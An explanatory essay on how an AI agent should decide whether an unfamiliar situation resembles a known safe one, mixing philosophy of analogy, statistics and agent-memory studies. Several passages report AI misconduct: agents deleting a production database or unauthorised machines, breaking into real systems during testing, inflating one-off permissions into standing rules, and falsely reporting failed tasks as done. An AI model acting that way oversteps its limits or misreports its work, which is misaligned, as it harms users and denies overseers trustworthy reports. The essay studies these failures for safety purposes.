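# How an AI agent should decide that an unfamiliar situation is like a familiar safe one

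## The decision and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer, sending messages or steering a vehicle, and chooses each action based on what it observes. Many of today's agents run on large language models and work for long stretches without a person watching every step. An agent often reaches a point where the obvious next action is one it has taken before without harm, but in different circumstances. It then has to judge whether the action is also safe in the new circumstances. A *source case* is a past situation with a known safe outcome, together with the action that led to that outcome. The *target situation* is the new situation the agent must judge.

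Suppose a maintenance agent frees disk space for a software company. Compiling a program leaves behind a build directory, a folder of intermediate files that anyone can regenerate from the source code. The agent has deleted 300 old build directories from the company's staging servers, where developers try out software before customers use it, and none of the deletions did any harm. It then finds a directory with a similar name on a server it does not know.

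The agent can read the directory's name and path, its size, the names and dates of the files inside, and the account that the operating system lists as owner. It can also tell that its own login works on this machine. It cannot see whose work depends on the directory, since the listed account may belong to a script that somebody set up years ago. It also cannot see whether a backup exists, or whether its permission for the staging servers extends to this one. A working login does not establish that permission, because a system will accept many commands that nobody has authorised. The agent could find out some of these facts by checking or asking, but it does not have them when the question comes up. Most of what it knows at that point is *surface features*, which are easy to notice but do not themselves affect whether the action causes harm. The features that do affect this, such as whose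 work depends on the directory and whether a backup exists, are *safety-relevant features*.

### Why the question always comes up

Researchers call the agent's situation at a given moment its *state*. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. *Reinforcement learning* is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a policy by acting, receiving a numerical reward for the results, and shifting towards the actions that brought more reward. In a very small world, the agent could look up its action in a table with a row for each state. According to *Generalization*, a chapter of the 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, such tables need too much memory in any larger world and make poor use of experience. The chapter's remedy starts from the expectation that similar states will usually have similar best actions.

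*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) allows for infinitely many states, because an agent in the real world will probably never see exactly the same one twice. In the maintenance agent's record, no two of the 300 directories held the same files on the same day. An agent that acted only in states it had met before would never act. Plaut and colleagues also argue that any sufficiently general agent will meet new scenarios once it is at work, so training it in a laboratory, where every mistake is recoverable, does not remove the problem. The 300th deletion therefore already rested on a judgement of likeness, as the 301st would, though the two differ in how much they depend on it.

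Plaut and colleagues turn this judgement into an explicit assumption, which they call local generalization. Write μ(s, a) for the probability of avoiding catastrophe (an irreparable error) when the agent takes action a in state s. Write π(s) for the action that a *mentor*, a person or system the agent can ask, would take in s. The assumption is that there is one constant L, the same for every pair of states, such that for any two states s and s′

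|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

The left side compares two actions the agent might take in s, the one the mentor would take there and the one the mentor recommended in the other state, s′. If the states are close, the second action can be only slightly more dangerous than the first. The same researchers note that without this assumption, no algorithm can be guaranteed to avoid catastrophe. The inequality does not specify how large L is or in what respects two servers have to be close, and those are the hard parts for the maintenance agent.

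The inequality also applies to a particular action in a state, not to the state as a whole, and the agent has to judge safety the same way. It may be able to read files safely on a server where it must not delete any. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) works through a case close to the directory example, in which an agent has to delete temporary files and then send a completion note. Its memory lists one directory as disposable and one address as the approved recipient. If both entries are still correct, both actions are safe. If the directory now holds shared results, deleting it is unsafe, but sending the note is still fine. If someone has replaced or planted the address, sending is unsafe, but the agent can still inspect the files without harm. Akewar and Ranjan add that the agent may have full permission to delete in that workspace and still destroy something that others now use.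 By the same reasoning, a thousand harmless file reads on the unknown server would give the maintenance agent very little reason to think a deletion there was harmless.

### The two errors and what they cost

A *false match* occurs when the agent judges the target to be like a safe source case, but the action is unsafe in the target. A *missed match* occurs when the agent judges the target to be unlike the safe source cases, but the action would have been safe.

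An agent that mistakes an unfamiliar situation for a familiar safe one can do permanent harm. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume that turned out to hold the live database and its backups. Gizmodo quoted a chat log in which the agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments shared the volume. A language model's later account of its reasons is weak evidence of what caused its action, but the outcome is what one would expect if the agent applied a staging habit to a volume that was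 not confined to staging.

In other cases, agents have similarly treated one object as if it were another. OpenAI's 2026 system card for the GPT-5.6 models describes a user who authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines. The model could not find those names, so it chose three other machines without asking, killed the processes running on them and removed working copies of code, some of which may have held unsaved work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gives a smaller example, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user asked an agent to cancel a job and the agent tried to delete the one with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Both are mistakes about permission as much as about safety, but in each the agent relied on a resemblance when it could have checked the facts. Models have also broken into the systems of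 real companies after mistaking them for part of a simulated exercise, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

A single missed match usually does little harm. The disk stays full for another day, or a person has to answer a question. Frequent missed matches are a bigger problem. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent accept 93 percent of permission requests, and that people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention. We can't tell from this figure how many requests were needless, since users may have approved some they should have refused. But the findings suggest that an agent that asks too often makes people less likely to catch its false matches. OpenAI treats needless requests for confirmation as a fault, and one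 of its test environments checks whether agents ask permission when the task is already clear and no rule requires them to stop.

Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Akewar and Ranjan built a small simulator in which an agent's memories may be stale, contradictory or planted. An agent that acted on the best-supported reading of its evidence did something unsafe in 41.2 percent of episodes. When the agent acted only if the action was safe under every reading it still thought plausible, the rate fell to 2.5 percent, but the agent held back in 52.8 percent of episodes. These numbers depend on how misleading the designers made the evidence, so they are not estimates for real agents.

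### What the record can and cannot support

A machine-learning system's *training distribution* is the source of its training examples, and an input from a different source is *out-of-distribution*, or OOD. The same distinction applies to the agent's 300 deletions, which were all on one company's staging servers. If the next directory is also on those servers, the agent can be fairly confident that the chance of harm is below 1 percent, because at a 1 percent rate, a run of 300 harmless deletions would happen only about once in twenty tries. The calculation gives no bound for a directory on an unknown server.

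Even on the familiar servers, 1 percent may be too high. If losing a directory that somebody needed is more than about a hundred times as bad as asking a needless question, the count of 300 does not by itself justify going ahead. Most people would be comfortable with those deletions anyway, and I suspect they would be right if they knew what a build directory is and that its contents can be regenerated. Their confidence would come mainly from that knowledge and only a little from the count.

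A language-model agent also has two kinds of past experience. One is the record of its own actions, which someone can list. The other is the text and practice used to train the model, which nobody can list in full. A server may be missing from the agent's record but look ordinary because of its training, so an agent that relies on a general sense of familiarity may miss that it has no source case for that server.

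A program has to represent situations before it can compare them. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent an input, so that the distance between two lists can stand for how different the inputs are. A *similarity measure* is any rule that turns a pair of situations into a number for how alike they are, and distance between embeddings is a common choice. Whether this distance is useful depends on what the embedding captures. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm, which probably carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, an encoding that recorded only width would put a safe case beside a dangerous one, whereas a better encoding would place them far apart. An embedding of directories that mostly reflects their names has the same weakness, because a directory's ownership can change while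 its name stays the same.

The agent should express its verdict as a probability, which can be checked for calibration. Its probabilities are *calibrated* when they match how often its judgements prove right: of all the deletions to which it gives a 95 percent chance of being safe, about 95 percent should turn out safe. An agent that is calibrated on staging servers may not be calibrated elsewhere. A calibrated agent may also be unable to tell safe cases from unsafe ones. If 99 of every 100 directories are safe to delete, an agent that answers "99 percent" every time is perfectly calibrated, even though it gives the unsafe directory the same probability as the rest.

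### Where the question came from

Researchers in case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that took shape in the 1980s, first faced this question as the practical problem of when to reuse a past solution. De Mantaras, McSherry and colleagues, in *Retrieval, reuse, revision and retention in case-based reasoning*, describe the method as solving new problems by reusing, and if necessary adapting, the solutions to similar past problems. The program keeps a *case base*, a stored collection of past situations, actions and outcomes. It retrieves the cases closest to the new problem, tries their solution, revises it if it fails, and stores the result. Revision works well for a faulty diagnosis or a poor design that someone can correct on paper, but it is not much help after an agent has deleted something.

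OOD detection started from a fault in classifiers. A classifier trained to sort pictures into ten kinds will put a picture of an eleventh kind into one of the ten, often with high confidence, so researchers looked for scores that would flag inputs unlike the training data. The maintenance agent can use such a score to detect that the server is unusual, but not to determine whether deleting the directory would do harm, since many unusual servers hold only disposable files.

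In reinforcement learning, the difficulty was exploration. An agent ordinarily learns by trying things and accepting short-term losses for later gains, but a robot that a single bad move can wreck cannot learn this way. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) describes an agent that infers the safety of untried state-action pairs from noisy observations of those it has tried. The paper tests the method on digital terrain models, with a rover exploring an unknown map, and the algorithm also keeps the rover out of places with no safe way back. This comes closest to the maintenance agent's problem, but the method assumes that safety varies over the terrain in a regular way, which is often true of hillsides and may not be true of file servers with different owners.

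### The steps in order

For the maintenance agent, the decision breaks down as follows.

1. **Record the safe cases.** The agent needs to know what it did in each of the 300 deletions and on what evidence it counts them as harmless. A week without complaints is weaker evidence than a check that nothing broke.
2. **Notice that the situation is new.** A familiar directory name must not hide the fact that the server is unfamiliar.
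3. **Compare the target with the source cases.** The comparison has to cover the features that bear on deletion, including those the agent cannot yet see.
4. **Look for a misleading resemblance.** The agent asks what could make this directory look like the other 300 and still be one that somebody needs.
5. **Extend trust by small steps.** Reading the directory's metadata, or moving on to a server that differs from the known ones in only one respect, risks less than a leap to a wholly unfamiliar machine.
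6. **Choose whether to act, test, ask or stop.** The choice depends on how likely a false match is, how bad it would be, and what it would cost to find out more before deleting anything.

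## What makes a resemblance evidence of safety

The directory on the unknown server has a name like those of the 300 directories that the maintenance agent deleted safely. It also resembles them in countless trivial ways. In "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1970), the philosopher Nelson Goodman objected that any two things are alike in some respect, so calling them similar means very little until somebody names the respects that count. In his example of luggage at an airport, which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why. A spectator may compare bags by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about weight and the passenger about destination and ownership.

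One response to the objection is to count shared properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), John Stuart Mill held that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, the chance that they agree in a further one is 0.9. But the ratio depends on how someone lists the properties. "Contains compiler output" could count as one shared property, or as forty if each file type is listed separately. People arguing for a conclusion also tend to list the similarities and leave out the differences.

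Philosophers have tried to restrict which properties count toward similarity. *Two Conceptions of Similarity* discusses David Lewis's idea that only a sparse stock of properties makes things alike. A raven and a writing desk both belong to the class of ravens and writing desks, but that doesn't make them more similar. The restriction excludes contrived properties like this one, but it still admits properties that are irrelevant to the inference being made. *Determination, Uniformity, and Relevance* (Davies 1988) gives the example of two red robins. If the first has legs longer than its beak, an observer can reasonably expect the same of the second. If the first has a scratch on its beak, the observer should not expect a scratch on the second. The birds are equally similar in both cases, so a similarity score that ignores the conclusion can't separate the good inference from the bad one. An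 agent that uses a single embedding distance for every purpose has this problem, because it gets the same number whether it plans to read a directory or delete it.

### A causal link to the safe outcome

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher Mary Hesse set out an analogy as a table, with the source in one column and the target in the other. Horizontal relations are the likenesses and differences between the columns. Vertical relations connect the features within a column. For a resemblance to support an inference, Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal, so that the shared features tend to bring about the feature the reasoner wants to infer.

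In the agent's familiar cases, the deletions did no harm because the source code still existed and anyone who needed the files could regenerate them. The directory's name is less closely tied to the outcome. Build tools give certain default names to the directories they create, so such a name is a sign of reproducible contents when a tool assigned it, but not when a person typed it by hand.

Hesse also rejected an analogy once the two cases were known to differ in a causally relevant way. Physicists once modelled heat on a flowing fluid, and on Hesse's view the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that whether a difference is essential depends on the conclusion being drawn. For example, a change in a directory's owner hardly matters if the agent wants to measure the directory's size, but matters a great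 deal if the agent wants to delete the directory.

A causal link in the source is still not enough. Norton points out in *The Material Theory of Induction* that many failed analogies had one. For example, living underwater is causally connected with having gills in fish, but whales live underwater without them.

### Determinations

Davies and Russell, in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, asked what a reasoner would have to know for the conclusion of an analogy to follow with certainty. In their example, Bob and John own the same model of car from the same year. If John's car is worth about $3,500, Bob's probably is too, but John's car being red gives Bob no reason to expect his own to be red. Both arguments have the same form and true premises, so the first must be stronger because of background knowledge.

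Davies and Russell set two demands for that knowledge. It has to make the conclusion follow, and it must not make the source case redundant. "Every directory with these features is safe to delete" fails the second demand, because an agent that already knew this would have no use for its past cases. A *determination*, a statement that certain features together fix the answer, meets both. In its simplest form, for features P and an outcome Q, it is

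(∀x P(x) ⇒ Q(x)) ∨ (∀x P(x) ⇒ ¬Q(x))

Suppose a directory's chosen features determine whether deleting it is safe. Then deletion is either safe for every directory with those features or safe for none of them. Under this assumption, called a determination, the analogy is valid because if deleting one such directory is safe, deleting any other is safe too.

1. The agent has a source case S with P(S) and Q(S). The directory had the features, and deleting it was safe.
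2. If nothing with P were safe to delete, S would not have been safe. It was, so everything with P must be safe to delete.
3. The target T has P. Therefore Q(T), and deleting T is safe.

Without S, the agent could not have known which half of the determination was true. If the determination holds, one source case is also enough, and the other 299 deletions add no further evidence.

Where features take many values, the determination has the form of what database theorists call a functional dependency:

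F(x) = F(y) ⇒ G(x) = G(y), for all x and y

Here F is the list of features and G is the outcome. If the source and target match on every feature in F, they also match on G.

A determination also changes how an agent searches its memory. The agent first finds out which features settle the question, then looks for a past case that agrees on those features. Davies and Russell describe a program that has to work out the native language of Jack, a British man who is six feet tall. Its memory includes Giuseppe, an Italian man of the same height, and Jill, a British woman two inches shorter. Giuseppe matches Jack on more of the recorded facts, but the program has a rule that nationality determines native language (with an exception for the Swiss), so it goes straight to Jill and answers "English".

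Suppose the maintenance agent takes F to be the name pattern. The determination then requires any two directories with the same name pattern to be equally safe to delete, so one pair that differs is enough to refute it. The name pattern doesn't meet this requirement, because one directory called "build-old" may contain compiler output while another contains the only copy of an engineer's test results.

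Now let F be the directory's owner, whether its contents are reproducible, and whether any process is using it. A counterexample is much harder to find. If the directory belongs to the agent's own team, a compiler can recreate its contents, and no process is using it, then deleting it would hurt almost no one. The deletion could still cause harm, because a job that runs only on Sundays may need the files, or the compiler version that produced them may be gone. The agent can add such features to F, and adding an unnecessary feature never makes a true determination false. But the agent has to check each added feature on the unknown server, and fewer past cases will match on all of them.

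### Whether the link holds in the target

Determinations this tidy are rare, and philosophers have proposed looser tests. Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, defends a two-part test. The reasoner must first state explicitly the connection that held in the familiar case, then ask whether anything known about the new case would stop it from holding there. Bartha pictures an advocate presenting the analogy to a polite but moderately sceptical critic, much as one lawyer cites a precedent and another tries to show that it doesn't apply. The maintenance agent's advocate would argue that the earlier deletions were harmless because a compiler could regenerate the files. The critic would ask whether the source code for this directory still exists. If the agent knows that somebody has removed it, the analogy fails.

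Bartha's test looks for *known* obstacles, so an agent that knows almost nothing about a server will find none. The test is meant to show that a conclusion deserves investigation, which is a sensible standard for a scientist choosing the next experiment but too lenient for a deletion. Before deleting, the agent needs positive evidence that the connection holds on this server, such as a copy of the source code that it has located and can compile.

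Norton sets a stricter requirement and rejects general tests, arguing that only a particular fact that covers both systems can justify an inference from one to the other. Galileo saw bright points on the dark part of the Moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, and concluded that they were mountain tops. Norton thinks this argument is strong because sunlight travels in straight rays and casts shadows in the same way on the Earth and the Moon. Other likenesses between the two add nothing to the argument. For the maintenance agent, the corresponding fact might be that one build system creates and refills these directories on both servers. The agent could confirm that from configuration files, without measuring similarity.

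Bartha notes that Norton's covering fact can take the form of a determination, but objects that in many useful analogies nobody yet has such a fact. Nineteenth-century physicists compared the light given off by hydrogen with the tones of a tuning fork, and expected its frequencies to stand in whole-number ratios. They had no independent reason to think that atoms behave like tuning forks, since that was the idea they were testing. The idea was wrong but worth trying. Bartha's objection is a good one when applied to scientific discovery, where a wrong guess wastes some laboratory time. It carries much less weight when an agent is about to delete a directory on the guess that nobody needs it.

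### How people judge likeness

People seldom start from a determination when they judge two things to be alike. The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1977 that they weigh shared features against distinctive ones. In this *contrast model*, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

A and B are the features of the two things, f measures how much a set of features stands out, and θ, α and β set the weight of each part. If α and β differ, similarity depends on the direction of the comparison. Tversky's subjects judged North Korea to be more like China than China is like North Korea.

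Suppose f counts features and all three weights are 1. A directory that shares ten features with a safe source case but has a different owner scores 10 − 1 − 1 = 8. Another directory has the same owner, reproducible contents and no process using it, but differs in name, size, date and file format. It scores 3 − 4 − 4 = −5. The riskier directory therefore scores as far more similar to the safe case. Giving ownership a heavy weight in f would correct this, but someone would already have to know that ownership matters.

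Roger Shepard, another psychologist, argued in 1987 that generalisation follows a universal law. The tendency to respond to a new stimulus as to an old one falls off roughly exponentially with the distance d between them:

g(d) = e^(−kd)

The constant k sets how steeply the curve falls, and researchers reconstruct the distances from the subjects' responses. To explain the curve, Shepard supposed that an animal that finds one berry edible assumes it belongs to a region of edible things, without knowing the region's size or position. The closer another berry is to the first, the more likely it is to fall inside that region. This explanation, like the local generalization assumption of Plaut and colleagues, requires things with the same consequence to lie close together. Directories on a shared server may not meet that requirement, though berries may well do so.

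The psychologist Dedre Gentner separates shared attributes from shared relations. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993) illustrate this by comparing an atom to the solar system. The sun attracts the planets and is more massive than they are, which causes them to revolve around it, and this whole system carries over to the nucleus and its electrons. The sun's yellow colour does not carry over. The sun is also hotter than the planets, but that relation does not carry over either because it plays no part in the causal system. The directory's name and size are attributes, while "a compiler produces these files from that source code" is a relation.

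Comparing relations is better than comparing names, and language models also tend to rely on surface features. But Gentner's preference for the most extensive system of matching relations can mislead too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars matches Antarctica more fully than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, because it is also freezing. But cold makes life less likely, so the closer match gives the weaker argument. An agent has to know whether a shared relation makes harm more or less likely, and it cannot learn that from the structure of the match.

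### When the agent knows no determination

For many actions, nobody can list all the features that matter. Davies offers a statistical substitute called *uniformity*, which measures how often things that share a feature also share an outcome. It is calculated separately for each value of the feature and then averaged:

U(G | F) = (1/p) Σ wᵢ Pr{G(x) = G(y) | F(x) = F(y) = Pᵢ}

Here p is the number of values of F that the agent has met, Pᵢ is one of those values, and the weights wᵢ allow for better and worse samples. Davies imagines someone on a desert island who sees a green bird of an unknown species and wonders whether the next one will be green. Suppose the observer knows ten other species. In nine of them any two birds match in colour, while in the tenth, which is very common, two birds match 20 percent of the time. The average over species is 0.92. If nine in ten of the same-species pairs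 in the observer's experience come from the common species, the average over pairs is 0.28. Davies prefers the average over species because the observer is dealing with a new species.

For the maintenance agent, a server run by different people is like a new species. A feature is more useful evidence the more consistently it went with safe deletion across many such environments, but the agent's 300 deletions all come from one.

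The record has a further weakness. Davies measures the relevance of a feature by how far knowing it changes the chance that two cases match in outcome:

R(F, G) = |U(G | F) − Pr{G(x) = G(y)}|

All 300 deletions were safe, so any two of them match in outcome with probability 1, whatever their names or owners. Both terms equal 1, and every feature has zero relevance. Every feature still "determines" safety within this record in the logical sense, because the outcome never varies. In Davies's example, the colour of a man's shirt determines how many steps the Statue of Liberty has in the same sense, because the number of steps never changes. An agent cannot work out which features made deletions safe from a record in which every deletion was safe. It also needs some cases in which deletion did harm, or knowledge from elsewhere.

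Russell (1986), in *Preliminary Steps Toward the Automation of Induction*, explains how knowledge of other cases can support a generalisation from a single example. A traveller meets her first Italian, hears him speak Italian and concludes that all Italians do. When she learns that he is called Giuseppe, she does not conclude that all Italians are. She knows from other countries that people of the same nationality tend to share a language but have a variety of names. Russell requires such a regularity to have instances outside the case in question. A language-model agent may have learned regularities of this kind from what many organisations have written about build directories, and these could support a judgement about a server that the agent's own record does not cover.

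Whether statistical relevance is enough depends on what the agent means to do. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, which was also attracted to metal points. He knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction, but he thought lightning would probably share it and proposed an experiment to find out. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann saw that a new compound made mice curl their tails into an S, an effect previously known only from morphine, and guessed that it might also relieve pain. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people confirmed this. Statistical relevance was a good reason to run those tests. It can also justify acting where mistakes do little harm. A uniformity of 0.92 would mean a surprise about one time in twelve, which is acceptable for guessing the colour of birds but far too often for deleting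 other people's files.

### Medical devices cleared by resemblance

US regulators have relied on arguments from likeness for decades. Under the Food and Drug Administration's 510(k) process, a manufacturer can market a medical device by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to a *predicate*, an earlier device that is legally on the market. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* lists researchers' main complaints, including that the process equates substantial equivalence with safety and that manufacturers may use recalled devices as predicates. The second complaint looks serious in light of the argument about determinations, because if the shared features determine the outcome, a new device will share its predicate's faults as reliably as its safety.

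Predicate creep occurs when each new device differs slightly from the one before, such as in its material, power source or the part of the body it treats. After several clearances, the latest device may have little in common with the original. Researchers have named this as one cause of the failures of metal-on-metal hip implants and surgical meshes. This drift is possible because A can be like B, and B like C, when A is not much like C. A regulator could prevent drift on a fixed list of features by requiring each new device to match the previous one exactly on all of them. An agent that adds each successful deletion to its source cases and compares the next directory only with the latest case could drift in the same way.

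Most medical devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, so most recalls would involve 510(k) devices even if the process worked well. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* reports an analysis by Zuckerman and colleagues of 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that involved a reasonable chance of serious health problems or death. Of the recalled devices, 80 had come through the 510(k) process. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) reviewed 28,556 devices and found that 97 percent of those recalled had 510(k) clearance. But the hazard of recall was 2.7 times as high for devices that went through premarket approval, the stricter route that requires clinical trials, as for 510(k) devices, and the hazard of a high-risk recall was 7.3 times as high.

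This does not mean that resemblance is a better safeguard than a trial, because the stricter route is for more dangerous devices. Recall is also rare within some groups of 510(k) devices. In *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) counted 197 recalls among 3,194 devices, or 6.2 percent, and 11 of those recalls were in the most serious class. So clearance by resemblance is compatible with a fairly low rate of known failures. These figures do not show how much of that is due to the resemblance and how much to the devices being low-risk to begin with.

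### Analogy in AI safety cases

Developers of AI systems may argue from likeness in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes analogical reasoning among the kinds of reasoning a safety case can use, and comparison among its types of argument. It describes an argument as a rule that connects the evidence to the claim. If the claim is that a new model is safe because a similar model was safe in the same role, that rule has to be a determination or something close to one.

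A model's resemblance to an earlier one is evidence of safety only if the earlier model has a safe record and the two match on the features that affect harm. Lee and colleagues note that risks shift with fine-tuning, the software around a model and the setting in which people use it, so the comparison should include all three. It may still miss relevant features, because developers discover some of a model's capabilities only after training it. A match can also stop holding, since an outside supplier may update the model without notice.

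The baseline can be the weakest part of such an argument. Many AI systems are compared with people or older software that nobody formally certified, and the case for their safety is that they are no worse. If nobody has measured how often those people or that software caused harm, the comparison sets no upper limit on how often the new system will.

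## Keeping a record of cases known to be safe

The maintenance agent's log might hold 300 lines such as "deleted build-0412, OK". A line like this is of little use as a source case because it omits the features that affected the risk of harm, which the agent needs to compare that deletion with a new one. The agent has to record these features at the time, because nobody can check who owned a directory once it is gone. A usable source case has six entries, filled in here for one deletion.

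| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Situation | Staging server 4; the agent's own team owns the directory; a compiler can recreate the files from source code that still exists; no process is using them |
| Action | Deleted the whole directory without a backup |
| Permission relied on | The staging team's request to delete build directories older than 30 days on staging servers |
| Outcome | Later builds worked and nobody lost files |
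| How the agent checked | Rebuilt the project the same day; confirmed a week later that every scheduled job had run |
| Date | 3 March 2026 |

An agent can easily record a permission too broadly. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models routine coding chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. One note begins "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions", which turns a remark about one chore into a standing rule. Of 599 such notes, 93 percent were broader than the user's instruction.

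The researchers then loaded the notes into new sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks, such as a change to a company's payments. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped a necessary check in under 1 percent of episodes. With notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66 to 81 percent, depending on the type of task, and Opus in 35 to 58 percent. Full transcripts of the original chores, which keep the permission in its context, usually led to lower rates than the notes did, but these still ranged from 10 to 60 percent. An accurate permission entry therefore helps, but the agent also has to compare it with the current task. Acting unchecked was wrong in every test task, so these rates measure how far the habit carries over, not how often deployed agents cause harm.

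The date matters because a case can go out of date without anyone telling the agent. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built small calendar, task-list and mail services, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar called a field "attendees" and the other called it "guests". Six models completed a task on one version and then received a similar task on the same version or the other. In some runs, the documentation did not explain what a value meant, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or lowest. In these runs, agents succeeded 63 percent of the time with no earlier task, 100 percent with a valid earlier case and 23 percent with an out-of-date one.

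Agents often repeated the old call even when the tool's current definition listed the new field, and they succeeded only 49 percent of the time. If the record of the old call had included a date, they could have compared it with the service's version history to see whether the service had changed since then.

### Verified harmless, or no complaint received

An outcome is *verified harmless* when someone has looked for the harm the action could have done and found none. "No complaint received" means only that nobody has reported any harm. If an agent deletes files on Monday that a team uses only for a Sunday job, the team won't notice until Sunday, and may then blame a disk fault. A lack of complaints is better evidence the longer it lasts, and the more likely it is that the people affected would know whom to tell.

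An agent's own report that a task went well can be even weaker evidence. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, when a call used the outdated field, the calendar accepted the call but ignored the field and stored the event without participants. In 347 of the 348 failures among runs with complete documentation, the agent told the user that the task was done. An agent that logged its own reports as outcomes would have recorded all 347 failures as successes.

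Checking the stored result after each write fixed the problem but more than doubled the number of model calls. Recording the check along with the case also helps. When the researchers gave agents a handwritten history that included one checking step, most of the harm from outdated experience disappeared because the agents copied the check as well as the call.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the agent has verified n deletions as harmless, and each had the same unknown chance p of doing harm, independently of the others. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the harm rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

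(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 clean deletions, the bound is 3/300, the 1 percent used earlier. If a harmful deletion would do enough damage to require a bound of 0.1 percent, the agent needs 3,000 clean cases.

A Bayesian calculation starts from a *prior*, a distribution over the possible safe rates before any evidence comes in. A uniform prior treats every safe rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n safe cases and no unsafe ones, the probability that the safe rate lies below x is then x^(n+1). Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95 percent lower bound on the safe rate:

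x = 0.05^(1/(n+1))

For 20 safe cases the bound is 0.05^(1/21), or about 0.87. If one of the 20 had been unsafe, it would be about 0.79. For 300 safe cases it is 0.99, which agrees with the 3/n rule. LiSA, a safety system for language-model agents, uses a lower bound of this kind. The prior has more influence when there are few cases, and a uniform prior is rather pessimistic for build directories because it assigns a 50% probability to most deletions being harmful.

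Both bounds hold only for new cases drawn in the same way as the old ones, so again they don't cover the unknown server. The record must also include every deletion of the kind in question. If the agent leaves out the harmful ones, the record will show only safe deletions, whatever the actual risk.

Independence is easy to overlook. Suppose the agent made its 300 deletions in 12 clean-ups, each covering one project, and the directories within a project were either all disposable or all needed. It then has only 12 independent cases, and the upper bound on the harm rate is about 22 percent. (The 3/n shortcut, which is rough for small n, gives 25.)

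Unverified cases also count for less. If people report only a fraction c of the harm, the bound on the harm rate becomes 3/(cn). With one harm in five reported, the harm rate could still be as high as 5 percent after 300 deletions without a complaint. A record of 40 verified and 260 unverified deletions would count as 40 + 260/5 = 92 verified ones, which gives a bound of about 3.3 percent. The agent will seldom know c, so it does better to verify a random sample of its deletions than to guess how often people complain.

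### Agents copy what they have stored

A language-model agent typically retrieves a few stored cases that resemble the new task and puts them in its prompt as examples. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents of this kind, mostly running on the small model GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about medical records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on networked devices. The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern the researchers call *experience-following*. This helps when the stored output is right, but the agent also tends to repeat errors in stored outputs, and if it stores the result, the error can recur in later tasks.

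They compared four rules for what to store. The figures are the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| What entered memory | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a fixed starting set | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Outputs that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Outputs that agreed with the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

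Agents did worse when they stored every new case than when they stored no new ones, though only barely for network attacks. The researchers reran the driving agent with the correct path substituted into each retrieved case to see how much of the harm came from copied errors. The ordinary agent fell further behind this error-free version over time when it stored every case or when a language model chose which cases to store. It caught up when the answer key was used to choose them. A deployed agent has no answer key, so its closest substitute is verified outcomes.

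### Successful cases can make an agent less safe

Xiong and colleagues measured whether agents completed their tasks correctly. But an agent can complete a task, earn approval for it and still learn something harmful. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this kind of harmful change *misevolution*, or *memory misevolution* when it comes from stored experience. They had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on real software bugs for three rounds and write down the strategies it learned. With those strategies in its prompt, and without any retraining, the agent refused 54.4 percent of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4 percent.

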